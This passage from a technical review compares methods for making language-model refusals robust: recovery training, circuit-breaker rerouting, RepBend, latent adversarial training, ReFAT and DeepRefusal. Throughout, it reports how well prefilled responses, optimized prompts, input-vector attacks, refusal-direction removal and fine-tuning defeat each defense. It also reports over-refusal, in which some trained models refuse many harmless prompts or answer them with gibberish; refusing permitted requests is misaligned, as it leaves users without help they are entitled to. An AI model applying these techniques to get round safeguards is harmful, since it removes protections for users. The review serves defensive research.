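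The classifier might have learned differences in style, because its harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections. But it also worked on other test sets. It caught at least 99.7% of the harmful answers to Gemma's test requests and wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest prompts.

The models therefore have the information they need to refuse late in a response, but they may not detect the harm while writing. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to decide whether to refuse at these template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal, and attention lets the tokens draw on everything written before them. The model may assess the harm only when these tokens appear, which is consistent with the weaker separation at ordinary response tokens.

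### What recovery training deepens

Recovery training makes refusal possible later in a response, but refusal becomes less likely as the number of harmful tokens grows. The recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but only 47% to 61% of the time after 500. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues looked for refusals in the next 50 tokens, so the rates after 500 tokens correspond to a refusal chance of about 1.3% to 1.9% per token, if that chance is constant. This is close to the 2% in the worked example.

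Direct tests of recovery like this one are better evidence of depth than the divergence curve. All positions share the same weights, so training on the opening can also shift later predictions as a side effect. Young therefore predicts that a model can differ from its base late in a response without being any more likely to recover. Similarly, the lower attack success that Kumar and colleagues report on prefilled responses is more convincing than the suppression they measure, because a model may avoid one unsafe wording and choose another.

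Safety can also depend on a single decision even when divergence is spread over many tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, and then its reply. The divergence spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe.

Greater token depth does not make safety much harder to remove, either. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary instructions, and its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10% within 50 steps. The classifier on the inserted tokens still caught more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps, which is similar to Cao and colleagues' finding that recognition of harm outlasts refusal. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained Llama-2 lost less safety than the original during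 harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove its safety. As described earlier, removing one direction also largely disabled refusal in the recovery-trained model that Xie and colleagues tested.

### Costs in capability and over-refusal

The measured losses in general ability are mostly small, while over-refusal varies widely:

| Method and model | General ability, before and after | Over-refusal |
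|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.8% to 49.5% of answers preferred to a fixed competitor's | higher than in the original model |
| Recovery examples, Gemma-2-9B | not compared here | XSTest: 14.0% to 12.8% |
| DeRTa, Llama-3-70B | average of three tests: 81.9 to 81.4 | XSTest: 18.8% to 64.0% |
| Backtracking, Llama-3-8B | conversation score: 6.68 to 7.12 | almost no resets on ordinary requests |
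| Backtracking, Gemma-2-2B | conversation score: 5.20 to 4.96 | almost no resets on ordinary requests |
| Staged curriculum, three models | two tests: changes of about 3 points at most | XSTest: at or near zero |

For DeRTa, backtracking and the curriculum, the "before" model is one with ordinary safety training, but for recovery examples it is the released chat model.

DeRTa's most serious drawback is over-refusal. Its training makes "sorry" a correct continuation everywhere in harmful answers, which apparently also makes "sorry" more likely when a harmless request looks dangerous. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, over-refusal on the remaining examples fell to 18.0%. Average attack success over six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, still far below the 70.6% after ordinary safety training. Because the added examples came from the same set as the test,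 over-refusal of other kinds of harmless requests may have fallen less.

Backtracking slows generation. On safety prompts, users waited about one second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Some of this slowdown was unnecessary, because the model sometimes reset after a safe beginning. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and kept a similar level of safety.

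## Representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation rerouting, which scores a model's activations, whereas the training methods in the previous section all score the text it writes. Representation rerouting changes the residual stream when the model processes harmful text, so that the model cannot continue that text coherently. The paper compares this to an electrical circuit breaker, which cuts the current in an overloaded circuit. The name does not refer to refusal circuits, and the method does not search for the components that produce harmful answers.

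### The training objective

The method uses two sets of text:

- The **circuit-breaker set** contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored language model.
- The **retain set** contains text that the model should process as before. It includes ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts and, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusals of harmful requests.

A model that already refuses well may not enter a harmful state when given a harmful request. The researchers therefore added examples containing the harmful answer without the request. For Llama-3, this lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

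At each training step, a frozen copy of the original model and the copy in training read the same text. Call their activations at a chosen layer h_old and h_new. There is one loss for each set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|_2$$

The first is zero once the activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The second is zero if the activations on retained text have not moved. The total loss at step t of T is

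$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the loss that disrupts harmful activations therefore fell from about 10 at the start of training to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the loss that preserves other activations rose from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5.

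The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to every token of both the request and the answer. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small updates (adapters) to chosen weight matrices. They put adapters only in layers 0 to 20, so later layers were unchanged. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Suppose that the old activation on a harmful text is (3, 4). The rerouting loss for several new activations is:

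| New activation | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The loss depends only on the angle between the old and new activations, so (40, −30) and (4, −3) give the same loss. It also rules out the old direction without specifying a new one. In two dimensions, only one line is at right angles to the old activation, but Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so many new directions are possible.

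Unlike rerouting, an earlier unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes unwanted activations towards a fixed random vector. When Zou and colleagues used the RMU loss on Llama-3, training did not converge. On Mistral-7B, RMU lowered attack success further than rerouting did (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model's conversation score was also lower (7.1 against 7.5).

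### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two chat models on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks:

| Test | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Rewording by another language model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
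| Prefilled response | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimized input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations steered towards compliance | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average attack success, all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Training used none of these attacks. A version of Mistral-7B trained specifically against optimized text resisted that attack slightly better (7.8% success), but attacks succeeded against it 31.7% of the time on average, and its conversation score fell to 6.00.

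The largest drop on any capability test was about two points, on commonsense sentence completion. Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems hardly changed (78.6% to 78.5%), though a later section covers a disputed figure for this test.

The 3.3% result for prefilled responses comes from a relatively weak attack. The supplied openings only agreed to the request and repeated it, without any harmful instructions, and Zou and colleagues note that more specific openings can be more effective. The result is therefore not comparable with those in the previous section, where the tests supplied dozens or hundreds of tokens of a harmful answer.

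Rerouting also worked outside ordinary chat. In a model that accepts images, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3% when the researchers altered the images to provoke harmful answers. When they tested Llama-3 as an agent and forced it to begin its response with a call to a software function, rerouting reduced compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a general test of function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

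### Where the activations diverge

To see when rerouting takes effect, Zou and colleagues gave the original and rerouted models the same opening of a harmful answer and compared their activations token by token. The activations remained similar at layer 5, but from layer 10 onwards their cosine similarity fell sharply while the models were still processing the supplied opening. The activation norms often became much larger too, which the loss permits but does not require.

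In one example with Mistral-7B, the researchers disguised the spelling of a key word in the opening, and the activations diverged only after the model began to write. Rerouting can therefore take effect partway through a response, when the harmful content becomes clear. However, the analysis covers only a few prompts, and the loss directly trains for a change at layers 10 and 20.

### Interruption instead of refusal

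Refusal training teaches the model to write a safe answer, whereas rerouting only makes the harmful answer hard to continue, so a rerouted model may output nonsense. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rerouted Llama-3 answered a dangerous chemistry request with "It's crucial. In. For."

Llama-3 usually still refuses in the ordinary way, because the retain set includes refusals. Rerouting acts as a backup when an attack gets past refusal. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of the retain set, average attack success fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's conversation score also fell.

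They also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its response whenever a classifier detected harm in its activations. On five tests, the better of their two classifiers lowered Llama-3's average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting lowered it to 3.1%. Detection alone provided most of the protection that rerouting did, at least against attackers who were not trying to fool the classifier.

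When a rerouted model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user may receive gibberish and no explanation. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal by counting both refusal phrases and very improbable text. On 500 ordinary requests, the rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

Yousefpour and colleagues found a much larger effect with harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. The original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of them, while the rerouted model that Zou and colleagues released answered 52.4%. The two models were almost equal on XSTest (85.1% and 85.8%), but XSTest was part of the retain set, so it is a poor test of over-refusal for the rerouted model.

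Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own rerouted Llama-3 with different data and settings. It answered 89.2% of the jailbreak-like prompts, and its average attack success rate was 8.6%, close to the released model's 8.0%. The severe over-refusal therefore seems to come from the training data or settings, not the rerouting loss.

### Independent tests of robustness

Later tests confirm that rerouting protects well against many text attacks. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the released Llama-3 models on 80 requests. Rerouting lowered the success rate of one strong attack, which optimizes text in the prompt, from 52.5% to 13.8%.

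The protection is weaker for kinds of harm that the training data did not cover. When Yousefpour and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 model, it complied with 13.4% of plain HarmBench requests, compared with the 1.2% that Zou and colleagues reported. One reason may be that the newer test included requests for copyrighted song lyrics, at least one of which the model fulfilled. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, they had found that protection depends on how closely the test resembles the training data.

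The most serious challenge comes from attacks on the input vectors, the numerical form in which a model receives its prompt. Zou and colleagues had reported that such an attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests for the rerouted Mistral-7B and 9.6% for the rerouted Llama-3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used a stronger version of that attack, which succeeded on 100% of requests for both models.

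Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 answers to each request, which gave the attack more chances to succeed and explains part of the difference. But even before they added the extra answers, the attack succeeded 57.2% and 51.7% of the time. It also succeeded on 100% of requests for three other models, so the weakness is not specific to rerouting.

The choice of judge matters even more than usual when a model produces nonsense. Simko and colleagues ran their own version of the attack on the rerouted Llama-3 and measured a success rate of 90.2% with HarmBench's automated judge but 29.3% with StrongREJECT's. They suggest that the HarmBench judge often labels an answer harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is incoherent. But Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers that the HarmBench judge had counted as harmful and disagreed with it on only one, so some attacks do recover usable harmful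 answers.

Zou and colleagues call this attack "unrealistically strong" and limit their claims to single-turn conversations. Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can send only text. It is a practical concern for open models, because anyone can supply input vectors to them directly.

### Erased, hidden or redirected?

A model that stops giving harmful answers may have lost the knowledge behind them. It may instead process that knowledge as before and suppress it just before the output, or its activations may take a different path whenever the subject comes up. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

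| Test | Knowledge erased | Knowledge hidden at the output | Processing redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare activations with the original model's | differ | similar until the last layers | differ from the trained layers onwards |
| Fine-tune on unrelated text | knowledge stays lost | knowledge may return | knowledge may return |
| Put the answer in the prompt | model can use it | model may fail to use it | model may fail to use it |

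Minimizing the rerouting loss does not guarantee that training erases the information in harmful activations. Suppose training rotates every harmful activation by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) becomes (4, −3) and (4, 3) becomes (3, −4). The loss is now zero for both, but no information is lost, because rotating them back recovers the originals. A classifier trained on the old activations might fail on the rotated ones, but a new classifier trained on the rotated activations could do as well as the old one did before.

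The best evidence that rerouting leaves knowledge in a model's weights comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data of some models and applied rerouting to a model trained on all the data. Both methods lowered scores on questions about the subject. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The rerouted model's scores quickly recovered, while the scores of the models trained on filtered data did not improve. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the rerouted model the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in its weights.

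O'Brien and colleagues also gave models a passage containing the answer to the question they were asked. The models trained on filtered data could use the passage, but those with rerouting often could not. Rerouting therefore interferes with how a model processes the subject, including information it has just read. This protection failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the passage.

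These results and the divergence that Zou and colleagues saw from layer 10 favor redirection. The method's design also supports this interpretation, since it keeps the original weights underneath the adapters and leaves the layers after 20 unchanged. The evidence is limited because O'Brien and colleagues rerouted factual knowledge in models without chat training, while Zou and colleagues rerouted harmful answers in chat models.

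Studies of RMU, the earlier method, reach similar conclusions. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as a kind of switch that distorts the activations of all later tokens once the model detects a hazardous concept. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored the lost performance. Copying activations from the original model into one trained with RMU also restores the answers, but *Representational Inertia* (2026) cautions that the copied activations may themselves supply the knowledge.

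A model trained with rerouting must still be able to recognize harm, because it has to treat harmful and harmless text differently. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a related method moved activations on harmful and harmless prompts further apart than they were in the original Llama-3, especially in later layers.

### RepBend and other successors

That method is Representation Bending, or RepBend, which Yousefpour and colleagues developed from rerouting. It has four terms:

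$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\|v_u\|_2 \;-\; \beta\, C \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

- v_s is the change in the model's activations on safe text, which the first term keeps small.
- v_u is the change on unsafe text, which the second term makes large.
- C is the average cosine similarity between the new activations on different harmful requests. Increasing it draws them towards a common state, which should lead to consistent refusals instead of random text.
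- KL is the divergence between the original and new models' predictions on safe text.

The rerouting loss has no further effect once the activations are at right angles, while RepBend's second term rewards greater distance without limit. Simko and colleagues point out that training can therefore diverge unless the researcher chooses carefully when to stop. Yousefpour and colleagues report that results can be sensitive to the weights on the four terms. Without the third term, Llama-3 gave many more harmful answers.

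RepBend lowered the average success rate of eight attacks from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama-3 and from 60.6% to about 3% on Mistral-7B. Models that the same team trained with representation rerouting averaged 8.6% and 19.2%, respectively. Llama-3 with RepBend gave garbled answers to only 3 of 320 plain harmful requests, but when the researchers forced the model to start complying, it continued with random tokens. RepBend does not seem to erase harmful knowledge, since the model relearned harmful content when fine-tuned on it, but this test cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning.

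The two teams disagree about how much RepBend harms a model's general performance. Yousefpour and colleagues report that Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 74.5% to 73.0%. Simko and colleagues tested the released model and found a drop from 75.4% to 49.1%, as well as a drop from 46.4% to 2.1% on the version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answers. Its scores on multiple-choice tests changed much less, so the damage they saw mainly affected written answers. Differences in how the teams prompted the model may explain part of the disagreement.

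*TraceRouter++* (2026) argues that harmful and harmless computations share so much of the network that abruptly cutting off the harmful ones tends to damage the harmless ones. It proposes a smoother adjustment along paths that span several layers.

Simko and colleagues' own method replaces absolute distances with relative ones. For harmful text, the main term is

$$\max\big(0,\ d(h_{\text{new}}, c) - d(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}}) + m\big)$$

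where d is a distance, c is the average of the new harmful activations, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once a new activation is closer to c than to its old value by at least m, so the push has a limit, as in rerouting. A matching term keeps harmless activations close to their old values and away from c.

This method also generalized better to altered text. The researchers changed the capitalization of harmful examples or translated them, then measured how far training had moved the activations. In the rerouted Llama-3, the activations for the least affected version of each example moved on average 63% as far as those for the unaltered text. With this method, they moved 80% as far.

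In another version of the defense, Simko and colleagues inserted a small attack module between two layers during training. The module learned to push the model towards harmful answers, which gave the defense harder examples to train against. As scored by the StrongREJECT judge, the attack on input vectors succeeded 4.9% of the time against this version, 12.2% against the version without the module, 29.3% against rerouting and 39.0% against RepBend. The test used only 41 requests, so 4.9% is two successful attacks. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%, almost the same as the original model's.

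## Refusal-feature adversarial training

Training with the attack module that Simko and colleagues inserted is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to stay safe under attack. Finding a single attack in text can take thousands of runs of the model. Changing the activations directly takes much less compute. Latent adversarial training searches for a new harmful change for each batch of examples, while refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) and a later method, DeepRefusal, remove the refusal direction without searching.

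### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. The inner step finds a small change δ to the activations h on a harmful request that makes the model comply. The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses despite the change:

$$\text{inner: } \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; -\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

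$$\text{outer: } \min_{\theta}\; -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h+\delta)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

As before, y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a harmful answer. The limit ε keeps the change to the activations small. The last term trains the model on harmless conversations, with no change applied to the activations, so that the model stays useful.

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2 on some internal scale. A harmful request scores 3, and ε allows a change of up to 2. The inner step lowers the score to 1, and the model answers. The outer step can restore the refusal by raising the scores of harmful requests above 4, or by lowering the threshold below 1. But the lower threshold also makes the model refuse a harmless request that scores 1.5. The benign term discourages this, but only for harmless requests like those in the training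 data.

The full method changed the residual stream at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer, and only at prompt tokens. Attacks that prefilled the response succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after the full method. Attacks that added optimized text to the prompt succeeded 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9% of the time, respectively. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The full method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training.

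These results do not isolate the effect of changing activations inside the network, because the full method also made adversarial changes to the input vectors. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusal training with only the input-vector changes kept the success rate of every attack at or below 4.3%. The method may also reduce capability more than MMLU scores indicate. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a Llama-3 model trained this way scored 60.4% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, down from 75.4%.

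The inner step works better when it targets a specific harmful answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues changed it to only make refusals less likely, with no target answer, the trained model was much less resistant to prefilled responses and optimized text. However, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing versions of the method train on too narrow a range of harmful behavior, and proposes a search without fixed targets.

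Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesized that their method removes the circuitry behind harmful behavior, but they say their results do not yet confirm this. The method also may not spread refusal out. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier, untargeted version made refusal more concentrated in Llama-2-7B, as discussed in a later section.

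### Do different attacks suppress the same direction?

The search for δ is the computationally demanding part of latent adversarial training. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue that this search is unnecessary because very different attacks all suppress the refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature.

"Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training" tested four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B chat models: optimized text, rewordings by another language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and jailbreak templates written by people. For successful attacks, it measured how the model's average activation shifted compared with the plain request. In all but the earliest layers, the shift pointed away from the refusal direction much more than chance would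 predict.

They then reran the successful attacks, resetting the activation along the refusal direction to its average level on plain harmful requests. Attack success fell sharply for all four methods. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, but with the same reset, Llama-3's conversation score fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, so the model was not refusing everything.

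Coalson and Hong tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples against an attack that scrambles the word order of a request. The attack succeeded 82.0% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring this activation lowered attack success to 0.0%, while, as a control, adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%.

These experiments show that activation along the refusal direction is low during many successful attacks and that restoring it stops them. They do not show that every attack acts on this direction first. An attack that hides the harm in a request would also leave the activation low, and restoring it could still produce a refusal. *HARC* finds that some jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness direction instead, which fits this possibility.

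### Is removing the direction the worst case?

Adversarial training aims to make a model safe under the most damaging change within some limit. Yu and colleagues write this goal as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} z_\theta(h+\delta)\Big]$$

where z is a safety score that compares the likelihood of a refusal with that of a harmful answer. If the most damaging δ always lies close to the refusal direction, training can use that direction and skip the inner minimization.

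To test this, the researchers took harmful requests that each model refused and added 100 vectors of equal length to the activations, one at a time. One was the refusal direction from a particular layer, and the other 99 were random. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging.

Trying 99 random vectors is a weak test of the worst case. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3's activations, a random vector has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, and the best of 99 would reach about 0.04. Random vectors therefore rarely come close to a damaging direction, and an optimized vector could do much more harm. As an earlier section described, removing an optimized direction from a DeepRefusal model did more damage than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction may still be useful for training,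 even if it isn't the worst possible attack.

### The ReFAT training loop

ReFAT repeats three steps:

1. Every four weight updates, it runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the model and computes a new difference-in-means direction for each layer.
2. In about half of the updates, it removes these directions from the activations on harmful requests, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
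3. It trains the model to refuse the harmful requests and to answer the harmless ones, whose activations it leaves alone.

If p is the probability of removal and h′ is the activation after removal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, h')\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, h)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where x′ is a harmless request and y′ is a helpful answer. Yu and colleagues chose p = 0.5 because it gave the best balance between safety with and without attacks. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

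They recompute the directions because training keeps changing the weights, and a direction that controlled refusal at the start may no longer do so later. This is cheap. With 32 examples per update, running 64 extra prompts every four updates adds half a forward pass (a run of the model) per update. ReFAT therefore needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Latent adversarial training needs 11 of each, and R2D2, a method that searches for attack text during training, needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward ones. By total passes, ReFAT is about nine times cheaper than latent adversarial training and about 1,000 times cheaper than R2D2. (Yu and colleagues give 1,700 for R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone.)

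### Results for ReFAT

The researchers trained with LoRA on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 XSTest prompts, and compared ReFAT with refusal training on the same data. Each cell below gives the result for the original model, then after refusal training, then after ReFAT:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10.4 / 4.9 / 7.6% | 41.1 / 13.5 / 5.8% | 28.7 / 5.1 / 5.2% |
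| Optimized text | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3% | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6% | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6% |
| Rewording by another model | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5% | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8% | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8% |
| Direction removal | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4% | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1% | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8% |
| Conversation score (out of 10) | 7.24 / 6.85 / 6.98 | 7.02 / 6.70 / 6.94 | 6.60 / 6.46 / 6.53 |
| XSTest prompts answered | 97.2 / 96.4 / 97.6% | 92.4 / 88.4 / 88.4% | 89.2 / 88.4 / 88.7% |

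ReFAT improved resistance to text attacks even though its training included none, which supports the idea that these attacks and direction removal have something in common. On plain requests, it did better than refusal training only in Mistral-7B. Latent adversarial training did better than ReFAT against optimized text on Llama-3 (9.1%) but much worse against direction removal (45.0%), which ReFAT trains on.

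The removal test here differs from the usual one. Yu and colleagues set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero:

$$h' = h - \hat r(\hat r^\top h) + \bar r_S$$

Suppose harmless prompts average 2 along the direction and harmful ones average 5. Ordinary removal sets the value to 0, which may be unlike anything the model normally processes, while this version sets it to 2, the harmless average. This matters for Llama-3-8B, whose harmless prompts are not centered near zero. But the researchers used ordinary removal during training because the extra term slowed training and helped little.

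With the refusal direction removed, the ReFAT version of Llama-3 often began in a friendly tone and then refused. One answer to a request about identity theft opened with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" before declining. The original model began the same way but then gave the harmful answer. ReFAT therefore seems to have increased token depth somewhat, without using harmful openings in training.

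Some attacks with optimized text still worked, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts, since theirs were mostly in standard English.

Replication is a more serious problem. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison and tested DeepRefusal instead, because ReFAT has no official code and they "could not reliably reproduce its reported results".

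### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues keep the idea of removing the refusal direction in training but change how they apply it. They compute a single direction before training, check that it passes both causal tests, and use it throughout. They also remove it at random places in the network:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\; \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h_{\ell,t}), \qquad Q_\ell,\, M_{\ell,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

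Q is 1 with probability p for each layer ℓ, and M is 1 with probability p for each token t in that layer. Removal happens only when both are 1, so it affects a share p² of the positions, or a quarter at the recommended p = 0.5. The method samples separately for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and MLP modules.

DeepRefusal combines direction removal with the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. The model has to refuse after a harmful opening of 20 to 25 tokens, while part of its internal refusal signal is missing.

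Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU. Attack success changed as follows:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a coding task | 87.1 → 0.2% | 49.0 → 0.0% | 86.5 → 73.5% | 89.6 → 0.0% |
| Optimized text | 24.0 → 2.0% | 34.0 → 6.0% | 82.0 → 8.0% | 46.0 → 0.0% |
| Prefilled response | 86.8 → 0.4% | 30.1 → 0.0% | 95.8 → 0.2% | 17.5 → 0.0% |

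Mistral-7B remained vulnerable to requests hidden in code after refusal-feature adversarial training, so the method does not generalize equally well in every model. It did generalize well across languages, with attack success below 6% for all four models on harmful requests in French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam.

Coalson and Hong's independent tests gave broadly similar results. Across five models and six prompt-only attacks, the attack success rate was 3.3% against DeepRefusal, 2.1% against latent adversarial training and 11.1% against recovery training alone. DeepRefusal needed only one forward and one backward pass per update, the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

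DeepRefusal degrades the models more than Xie and colleagues' phrase "minimal degradation" suggests. Llama-3's MMLU accuracy hardly changed (63.8% to 63.6%), but its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. The other three models' conversation scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Much of this decline probably comes from the training data, because refusal training on the same data also lowered the scores, and lowered them more than DeepRefusal did in Mistral and Gemma.

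Over-refusal varied widely between models. In Coalson and Hong's tests, Llama-3-8B answered 98% of XSTest prompts before DeepRefusal and 70% after. The share fell from 98% to 34% for Gemma-2-2B and from 94% to 38% for the newer Granite-4.1-8B. The tests used only 50 prompts per model, but the drops are large. On ordinary instructions, every DeepRefusal model still answered at least 90%.

### Fixed and recomputed directions

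ReFAT recomputes the direction as the model changes, which seems sensible, since otherwise training might keep removing a direction that the model no longer uses. Xie and colleagues tested this choice by training variants of their method on Llama-3-8B:

| Direction removed in training | Attack success under direction removal | Prefilled response | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
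| Recomputed during training | 75.8% | 76.2% | 14.0% |
| A different direction for each layer | 77.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |

Recomputing the direction eliminated nearly all of the protection against direction removal. Xie and colleagues explain that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the causal tests. Removing a direction that does not control refusal gives the model nothing to overcome, so the training amounts to ordinary refusal training with harmful openings. Attack success after training without any removal was 77.7%, about the same as for the two unsuccessful variants, which supports this explanation.

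ReFAT uses recomputed directions that also differ between layers, yet Yu and colleagues reported only 10.4% attack success for the same Llama-3 model. Their removal test was weaker, succeeding 53.3% of the time on the original model, compared with 92.5% for Xie and colleagues' test. The judges and prompts also differed, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Prefilled responses succeeded 76.2% of the time against the variant with recomputed directions, which is another odd result. Xie and colleagues describe this variant as changing only the directions, so it should still have learned to recover from harmful openings, as the variant with a direction for each layer did. Something else may have gone wrong in that run. The test therefore suggests that recomputing the direction is easy to get wrong, but it doesn't show that the method cannot work.

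### How much to remove

Xie and colleagues also varied the removal probability p in Llama-3-8B. They tested each trained model by removing either the original direction, computed before training, or a new one computed from the trained model:

| p | Share of positions affected (p²) | Attack success, original direction removed | Attack success, new direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
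| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Over-refusal, measured as the share of 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that the model refused, rose from 20.0% to 49.5% as p increased from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the safety benefit was present at p = 0.5, while most of the increase in over-refusal came at higher values. One possible reason is that a model that can never use its clearest sign of harm has to refuse based on weaker evidence, such as alarming words, which harmless prompts also contain.

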